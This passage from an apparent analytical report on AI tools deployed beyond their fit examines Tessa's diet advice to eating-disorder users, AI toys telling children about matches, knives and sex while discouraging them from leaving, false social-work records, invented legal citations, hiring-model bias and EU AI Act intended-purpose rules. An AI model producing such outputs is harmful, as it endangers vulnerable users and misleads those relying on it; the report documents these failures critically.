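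The team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found some bad mistakes. One user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and the bot answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote such replies, and found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments it reviewed.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website in February 2022. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the bot how it supported people with these conditions. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the bot offered tips on losing one or two pounds a week, with no more than 2,000 calories a day and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Many people would find this advice unremarkable,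 but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

NEDA and Cass at first disagreed about how a scripted bot came to give diet advice. In a statement to Cheddar, published with *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA blamed a hack and said that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that Cass had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in 2022 as part of a systems upgrade, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

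So Cass did add a generative feature, and the disagreement is over whether NEDA had agreed to it. The feature is the most likely source of the advice Maxwell received, but it may not explain every bad reply. In October 2022 Tessa had urged the head of another eating disorder charity to eat "healthy" snacks such as fruit and avoid chips. Rauws attributed that reply to prewritten text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the original researchers, denied that her team had written it. Rauws did not identify the model behind the new feature, so although Tessa was clearly a scripted tool with generative AI added, the model may not have been a general-purpose one.

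Sharp, Torous and West (2023) conclude from the case, in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one that uses AI, nor results for an AI chatbot after an upgrade. NEDA learned very little about the software on its website in 2023 from the careful review of thousands of comments.

AI toys are mismatched with their audience from the start. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that companies sell these toys for children as young as three, while OpenAI bars anyone under 13 from using its models. OpenAI still let toymakers build on the models if they kept minors safe. It offered tools for detecting harmful content, but it was not clear whether toymakers had to use them.

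Murray and colleagues work for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that bought four toys and managed to test three. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. The researchers asked the toys about subjects such as knives, matches, pills and sex. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok, declined most questions about dangerous objects, and a small robot called Miko 3 often referred the child to a grown-up, though both said where to find plastic bags. By contrast, Combs (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed explicit sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes. It also brought up sexual ideas that the researchers had not mentioned, so their leading questions do not explain everything it said.

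The supplier and the toymaker both acted quickly. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025), and FoloToy stopped selling the bear while it did a safety audit. By December Kumma was on sale again. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG found that it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or talked about kinks. A model supplier can evidently force a change in a product it doesn't sell. But OpenAI acted only after an outside group had published its findings, and because the owner can switch models, a good result with one is little evidence of how the toy behaves with the others.

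Fixing Kumma also did not protect children who had other toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes tests of seven more chatbot toys that PIRG published in November 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions for finding dangerous objects. The panda, a $120 stuffed toy, produced a ten-point list of places to look for knives in a house and explained how to light a match.

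The two toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A manufacturer that asked each question once, at the start of a new conversation, could have missed the problem. Children may well talk to a favourite toy for longer than that, and two of the toys in the 2025 tests sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving.

The findings have put pressure on retailers and legislators. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026), a toy blog post, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the tested toys, and that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. Child advocacy groups want retailers to stop selling AI toys altogether (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). By early December, campaigners were also asking other states for bans (Common Dreams, 2026, *AI Toys Talking to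 Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand for Sale Bans*).

### No route to a person

NEDA closed its telephone and online helpline the same month Tessa failed. The helpline had run for more than twenty years, and nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In an email to volunteers that March, Thompson described a pivot to AI-assisted technology and called Tessa a "fully automated resource". She later said that the closure and the chatbot were separate decisions that people had conflated, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

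Even if the decisions were separate, closing the helpline changed who was likely to use the bot. The researchers had designed Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder. They had excluded women who screened positive for one from the trial group and referred them to sources of help, including the NEDA helpline. A charity that closes its helpline while promoting a chatbot can expect people who are already ill to try the chatbot. Tessa's scripts would have been a poor fit for many of them even without the generative feature.

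When NEDA withdrew Tessa, callers had neither the chatbot nor the helpline. The charity still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but these can't answer a frightened person's question. The loss of the helpline may well have affected more people than the chatbot's diet advice did, since only about 2,500 people had used the chatbot.

Letting users reach a person helps only if that person can correct the mistake. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada the day the chatbot answered and learned roughly what the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule against claiming it after the flight. Moffatt then spent months emailing the airline before going to the tribunal. The council's benefits adviser is instructed to refer anyone facing eviction to a telephone line, which protects them only if trained staff answer the calls.

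Young children are the least able to get help for themselves. A three-year-old cannot read a warning or tell when a toy's reply is odd enough to mention to an adult. To notice a problem, parents would have to overhear the conversation or check a record of it, but PIRG found that some of the toys it tested in 2025 had limited parental controls or none.

### What incidents can and cannot prove

An incident can disprove a claim that a failure is impossible. Fitzsimmons-Craft said Tessa's original design "couldn't go off the rails". NEDA believed it was still running that design, but a few screenshots showed that it was not.

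Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often a tool fails. The Markup asked about laws that it could check, and PIRG's researchers deliberately raised dangerous subjects. These are sensible ways to find faults, but ordinary users ask a different mix of questions. The same problem affects a risk assessment that Carley cites, in which the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children. That figure depends on the prompts, so the share of unsuitable responses a child hears could be higher or lower.

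Testers can estimate how often a tool gets a question wrong by asking it repeatedly. MyCity's bot once gave a reporter the correct answer about housing vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. If the bot had been wrong only half the time and each answer was independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the wrong answer was almost certainly the usual one at the time. We can't infer from this how the bot handled other questions, such as one on restaurant licences.

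All of these cases show a tool failing, but only Moffatt's has a documented loss, the C$650.88 that the tribunal awarded in damages. The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information from New York's bot. Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's users had received the diet advice. In PIRG's tests, adult researchers recorded what the toys produced and did not document an injury to any child.

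The lack of known injuries is only weak evidence that few people came to harm. Moffatt could prove the loss with a price, a screenshot of the bot's reply and a written policy that contradicted the reply. But a tenant turned away by a landlord would not know that a chatbot had played a part. Patients sometimes notice errors in an AI scribe's notes because they remember the consultation, but a first-time benefits claimant has no similar memory to check an answer against.

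Collections of incidents inherit these gaps and add others. The AI Incident Database files The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023) and dozens of other articles about Tessa under a single incident, so counting articles would measure publicity more than harm. Entries may also describe unconfirmed harm. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), from the organisation's AI incident monitor, refers to "potentially" causing legal violations and harm. Press reports can also get the technology wrong. The Hill, an American news outlet, for example, called Air Canada's chatbot an "AI chatbot".

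Tools that work seldom get the coverage Tessa did, so a reader who knew only those headlines would have a much darker view of eating disorder chatbots than the research supports. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a 2025 trial of an eating disorder chatbot called ED ESSI, found small to moderate improvements in patients' mental health. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among people who used a similar bot outside a trial, though a survey of users can't show that the bot caused any improvement. Both bots follow rules and use prewritten replies, so they are evidence for cautious design in this field, not for general-purpose models.

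## How a poor fit harms the workers who use, check or are judged by a tool

Suppose the council gives the benefits adviser to its own staff as well as to residents. A caseworker who uses it to draft letters may spend longer correcting them than writing them herself would have taken. Her manager, who signs the letters, may take the blame for an error he had little chance of noticing. If the personnel department uses the same model to rank job applications, some applicants may be denied an interview because of a ranking that nobody has checked against how well people do the job.

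### Extra work for the user

Someone has to read an AI tool's draft, correct it and sometimes start again. This work is easy to leave out of an estimate of the time the tool will save.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

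The researchers compared average completion times with and without AI, adjusting for task difficulty. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that takes two hours unaided, AI would therefore have added about 23 minutes, while the programmer would have thought it saved 24.

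Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They had to consider the AI's suggestions but accepted fewer than 44% of them.

The tool was a poor fit for the job. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew many unwritten conventions, while the AI had to handle projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. By contrast, programmers in an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI.

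METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For ten programmers who returned from the first trial, AI appeared to cut completion time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

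METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Others declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put some people off. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

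More recent evidence suggests large time savings for some programmers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its products as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied OpenAI's public Codex project and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an unaided expert more than 24 hours. Unlike the trials, neither analysis compares similar tasks done with and without AI, but together with METR's second trial they make the 19% slowdown a poor guide to programming today.

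The programmers' misjudgement of their own time may be a more lasting problem. If an employer asks staff how much time a tool saves, they may be confident but wrong about whether it saves any at all.

### Blame for the checker

A worker who signs off an AI tool's output usually answers for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how the nearest human operator can be unfairly blamed for the failure of a technology they had limited control over. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

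Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. One Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed and made it hard to see what was happening.

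Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account gave too little weight to the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A worker can make a real mistake and still get more than a fair share of the blame.

British social workers may now be in a similar position. Many record their meetings with AI transcription tools, which also draft documents from the conversation. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied their use in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers with experience of the tools and senior staff who bought or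 evaluated them (DIGIT, a technology news site).

Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that many of the social workers welcomed the tools. They described less time spent on administration, better relationships with the people in their care and a better balance between work and home. These benefits are plausible, since a social worker who is not taking notes can look at the person she is talking to. But given the results of METR's first trial, the reported time savings need checking against measured hours, and people who already use a tool may be more enthusiastic than colleagues who avoid it.

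The institute also found that the tools can put false statements into official records. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts, which could change how other professionals treat someone for years. The social workers took full responsibility for the output, but they held very different views of how accurate the tools were and what human oversight involved (Probation Institute, *Scribe and Prejudice*). They had little training or guidance. The institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch" (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*).

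This arrangement has the main features of a moral crumple zone, because an authority chooses the tool and decides how thoroughly to test it, while a social worker with no say in either decision is accountable for the record. The interviews show that workers have accepted responsibility for errors without an agreed way of finding them, but they cannot show how often errors get through or whether authorities have disciplined anyone unfairly.

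Lawyers face penalties for a similar failure, because they are responsible for the cases cited in court filings they sign. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, which are mostly invented citations. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material.

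The total includes many entries that do not record a lawyer being punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction. Among those that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. Like other collections of incidents, the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

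New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by 23 November, but was only a little over half finished, so the latest drop is smaller than it looks. The decline began from a high level, and American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026.

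Most invented citations are poor examples of a moral crumple zone, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists, and courts expected lawyers to read the authorities they cite long before language models. Some of the heaviest penalties also punish what a lawyer did after the mistake came to light. On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had cited four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She did not admit that she could not find the cases until the judge questioned her. The suspension also covered neglect of other clients, one of whom had won a large malpractice judgment against her, so it does not show the usual penalty for an AI error.

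Blame is harder to apportion when several people handle a filing. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The outcome is consistent with Elish's point that blame should depend on how much control a person had.

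Suppliers of legal software share some of the control because their marketing affects how carefully lawyers check its output. Vaquill AI counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries that name a product sold to lawyers. In one, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". This is sound advice for lawyers, but it does not address the supplier's part in the error.

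*Is this Citation on Point?* explains that a database search catches most cases that do not exist, but a real case that does not support the claim in the brief is harder to detect. To find that error, the lawyer has to read the judgment.

### Applicants ranked by an unvalidated model

An applicant has less control than a user or a checker, and often doesn't know that a model has ranked her. An employer can ask a general-purpose model to score each CV out of ten against a job advert, and the model will produce scores whether or not they predict how well someone would do the job. Unlike a bank testing a credit-scoring model on past loans, the employer has no evidence either way unless it compares the scores with the later work of the people it hired. Even then, it doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have done.

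Researchers can measure outcomes of this kind. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a randomised study of AI voice interviews. The study recorded job offers, how many people started work, how long they stayed and how productive they were. But human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire, so the study tested a new way of conducting interviews. Its results would not validate a model that ranks applicants itself.

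Researchers have paid more attention to bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models with a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. Researchers submit matched applications that differ in a signal of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. The audit covered more than 24,000 paired postings for each model.

The direction of the bias changed between generations of models. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, or about 212 extra favourable decisions in every 10,000 pairs. In 2024 the gap was 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants, and by 2026 the audit detected no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, also favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

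According to *BiasLab* (2026), an older audit by Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that language models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never preferred Black men's names to White men's. The 85% is how often White names came out ahead, while the newer audit measures by how much, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither figure should be assumed to hold for every current model. An employer that adjusted its scores in favour of Black applicants based on the 2023 results would have made the bias worse after switching to the 2024 model.

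The wording of a job advert can also change how a model treats applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this on models that anyone can download and run. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while coded language about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. Gender bias depended on whether an advert stressed assertive or cooperative qualities. A model might therefore show no gap on average but still treat applicants unequally for particular jobs. The paper recommends auditing the wording of adverts, which would cost most employers little, but its results may not apply to the closed models that many of them use.

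The lack of a racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 models is good news, but it doesn't make them fit for selecting applicants. A screener that ranked CVs at random would have no racial gap either, and would still deny interviews to some good applicants. Asking a model whether to use AI in hiring would not help, because the models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured it. The paper warns employers against relying on a model's opinion for that decision.

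### What human review needs

People often reply to these concerns that a person always reviews the output, which seems to reassure the public. In research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, people were fairly happy for an AI tool to take notes at a social care assessment if a human checked them, but strongly disliked having no human involved. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute is also hopeful about what transcription tools could do for social work, but warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) of potentially serious consequences if workers do not review the output properly.

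Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The hiring experiment *No Thoughts Just AI*, which *BiasLab* summarises, tested how far people follow a biased recommendation. Without AI, participants selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With advice from an AI that favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. They had shown no such preference when deciding alone, so they did not work as an independent check on the AI. The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average, and professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake may behave differently.

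*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that human review is weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, information and authority to correct the system.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an employer receives 300 applications and a recruiter needs three minutes to read each one properly, or 15 hours in total. If the employer buys a screening tool and allows two hours for review, the recruiter has 24 seconds per application. Most of the 13 hours saved come from cutting the review that was supposed to make the tool safe.

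A deployer cannot assume that a better tool with the same reviewer will produce a better record, because the reviewer may check less carefully when errors are rarer. If a transcription tool makes a serious error in one note out of fifty, a social worker who writes ten notes a week will see such an error about once every five weeks, and she may well read less carefully in between. If an upgrade halved the error rate from 4% to 2%, but reviewers went from catching 80% of errors to catching only half, the share of notes with an uncorrected error would rise from 0.8% to 1%. Nobody has shown that reviewers of social work notes relax this much, and a large enough improvement in the tool would outweigh the effect.

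A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the tool. The operators at Three Mile Island were attentive, but their instruments gave misleading readings. A social worker can check the tool's draft against her memory of a meeting, and will do so more reliably an hour later than at the end of the week. A recruiter who sees only the ten highest-ranked CVs cannot notice that the best applicant was ranked fortieth. The model's explanations don't necessarily help, because they can make unsupported reasons look authoritative, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out. A reason that links to the relevant line of the CV is more useful because the recruiter can check it.

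Software can do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors planted in the citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught all the non-existent cases and 84% of the misrepresented ones. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had missed in briefs written before language models. Newer models may well do better. But a lawyer who relied on this agent alone would have missed about one misrepresented case in six, so the software is best used to free time for reading the judgments.

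Authority means that the reviewer can reject the output or delay a decision without being worse off for it. Suppose a recruiter has to justify in writing every departure from the model's ranking but can accept the ranking with one click. She has the formal power to overrule the model, but the extra work gives her a good reason not to. The local counsel in Delaware presumably had the power to refuse to file the brief, but refusing may be hard for a lawyer who receives a document just before a deadline.

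An employer can test whether its reviewers are correcting the model's mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes an experiment that compares people working alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with a reason linked to evidence. It would record how long they take, how often they correct the model, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether they defer to the model more for some groups of applicants. A low correction rate alone could mean that reviewers have stopped looking or that the model is right. If people working alone reject many of the applicants the model chose, but people who see its ranking accept nearly all of them, the ranking is influencing the reviewers, and the employer should have them assess the CVs before they see it.

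## Who decides what a system is for: intended purpose in regulation

An employer who asks an office chatbot to rank job applicants may be using it for a task its maker never described. Someone should have evidence that the chatbot can do this task. Whether the maker or the employer must provide it depends largely on whose description of the chatbot's purpose counts in law.

Product regulation usually starts from the purpose the manufacturer declares, because regulators want evidence before anyone has used the product. Rubber gloves sold for washing dishes need no clinical evidence, but the same gloves sold for examining patients do. The declared purpose determines what the manufacturer tests and what an inspector checks. Sales law is based instead on the purpose that a particular buyer made known to the seller.

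A declared purpose works best when the product's design also limits its use. A product built on a language model often has no such limit, so the maker's declaration may be the only one, and the maker can change it by rewriting a web page. Declaring a narrow purpose also reduces the maker's legal duties, even though the product can still do just as much.

### Definitions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in its instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A *general-purpose AI system* is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a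 variety of purposes, directly or as part of another AI system.

Whether a product is a general-purpose system depends on what it can do, but its intended purpose is what the provider has declared. A provider can therefore intend a general-purpose system for a single job.

Purpose matters most in deciding whether a system is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

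Suppose a council in Ireland buys a version of the benefits adviser. It probably falls within Annex III if the contractor sells it to work out whether an applicant qualifies for housing support, but probably not if the contractor sells it to explain the rules, even though the software could be the same.

Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. A contractor whose declared purpose keeps the adviser out of the high-risk category has no such duty under the Act, even if it can foresee that councils will use the adviser to decide claims.

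### How a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the Irish council buys the adviser to explain the rules, then starts using it to decide who gets housing support. The system was not classed as high-risk when the contractor put it on the market, but the council's new use is listed in Annex III. Under Article 25(1)(c), the adviser is now a high-risk system and the council is its provider. The clause expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the same can happen to an employer who turns an office chatbot into a screening tool.

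The council would then have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, test its accuracy, register it and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and few councils have done anything similar.

Under Article 25, an organisation also becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Substantial modification can include changing the purpose that the original provider assessed. A college that used a high-risk recruitment tool to grade exams would probably meet that test.

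It is less clear when unusual use becomes a change of purpose. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's materials, which a deployer does not write. One manager pasting three CVs into a chatbot looks like foreseeable misuse, while a personnel department doing so for every vacancy looks like a change of purpose. The Act does not specify how many uses, or what form of approval, would separate the two.

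Under Article 25(2), the contractor stops being the provider of the council's system, but it must still give the council the information, reasonable technical access and help needed to comply. The contractor does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and access it needs. Those suppliers would normally include the company that rents out the model.

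The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, now allows fines for breaches of both paragraphs. Under the Act, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of this kind. This gives suppliers a stronger reason to cooperate. But a council that ignores a clear exclusion could still have all the duties of a provider and no right to the contractor's documents.

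If the contractor already sells the adviser for eligibility decisions, the contractor remains the provider and the council has the lighter duties of a deployer under Article 26. The council must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

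Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Applicants and claimants have a right to know when a deployer uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

### A system presented as suitable for everything

The most difficult case is an assistant whose provider declares no particular purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify many such products as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

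Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this. Suppose a firm sells an assistant "for every team" and bans its use in recruitment in the terms, but its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best CVs. Under the draft, the website would override the ban. The firm might keep the product out of the category by removing the picture and repeating the exclusion clearly in its manual, contracts and sales material. An employer who still used the assistant to rank applicants could become the provider under Article 25.

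The classification therefore determines who has which duties. If the assistant is already high-risk, its maker has the provider's duties and the employer who uses it for recruitment has the deployer's. If it is not, the employer may have both. Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the draft changes assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants.

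The competing view is that the user determines the purpose. The argument is that a company selling a general assistant has no particular intention about recruitment, and that the assistant acquires that purpose only when an employer uses it to screen CVs. Article 25 gives this view some support. Its clause on changed purposes covers general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so legislators evidently expected such systems to exist and other organisations to change their purpose. A practical argument for the view is that no company could easily produce good evidence that one product suits every use in the eight areas Annex III covers, which include policing, migration and education.

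The Act's wording better supports the Commission's reading. The Act defines purpose by what the provider intends and publishes, and a company that advertises an assistant for all office work has published a very broad purpose. In explaining the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council also say that the provider determines intended purpose, although in a passage about safety components. Under the Commission's reading, Article 25 would still apply to general systems whose providers had consistently excluded high-risk uses. The user-based view would also place the heaviest duties on the party that usually knows least about the model.

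The draft is less convincing on foreseeability. The European Commission follows the Act in treating foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but then gives foreseeability as a reason for placing a use inside it. Whether a foreseeable use falls inside or outside depends on whether the provider has properly excluded it, and therefore depends heavily on how the provider words its documents.

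That could limit the practical effect. A provider can avoid the high-risk category by writing consistent exclusions, and the draft's general principles do not require the provider to make the product refuse the excluded tasks. If small firms use the assistant for recruitment without noticing the exclusion, they may have duties they do not know about. Making the assistant refuse to rank CVs would protect applicants more than adding another sentence to the manual, although a determined employer could still reword the request.

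The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when unusual use becomes a change of purpose.

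### The delay, and a ban that looks beyond purpose

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July, moved the start date for Annex III uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates changed mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, had just appeared and the others were still in development.

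A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date comes under the Act's duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An Irish council that bought an eligibility tool in November 2027 might therefore use it for almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. Whether older systems stay outside these duties will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design, because suppliers now replace models often.

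The same regulation also contains a rule that providers cannot avoid just by declaring a harmless purpose for their systems. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council explain that the ban covers systems intended to produce such content, as well as systems where it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

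So when legislators want to, they can regulate what a system foreseeably does. Doing so is easier here because the forbidden output is narrow and recognisable in itself. An unsuitable use of a benefits adviser is harder to define, since a paragraph that is helpful as an explanation may be harmful as the basis for refusing a claim.

### Two identical scribes in Britain

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), faced a similar problem with AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the written note. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, sets out when such a product is a medical device. Under British law, this depends on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The labelling, instructions and promotional material are the evidence of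 that intention.

Three of the MHRA's nine examples show how this works:

| Example | What the scribe does | How the manufacturer presents it | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises the consultation | As administrative help | No |
| 7 | Summarises the consultation | As a guide to diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| 6 | Summarises, and suggests diagnoses or treatments on request | As administrative help, with "insights" as a selling point | Yes |

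In example 2, the clinician reviews and corrects the summary before saving it to the patient's record. The scribe adds no recommendations or information beyond what the clinician and patient discussed. The product in example 7 functions identically but is a medical device, solely because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

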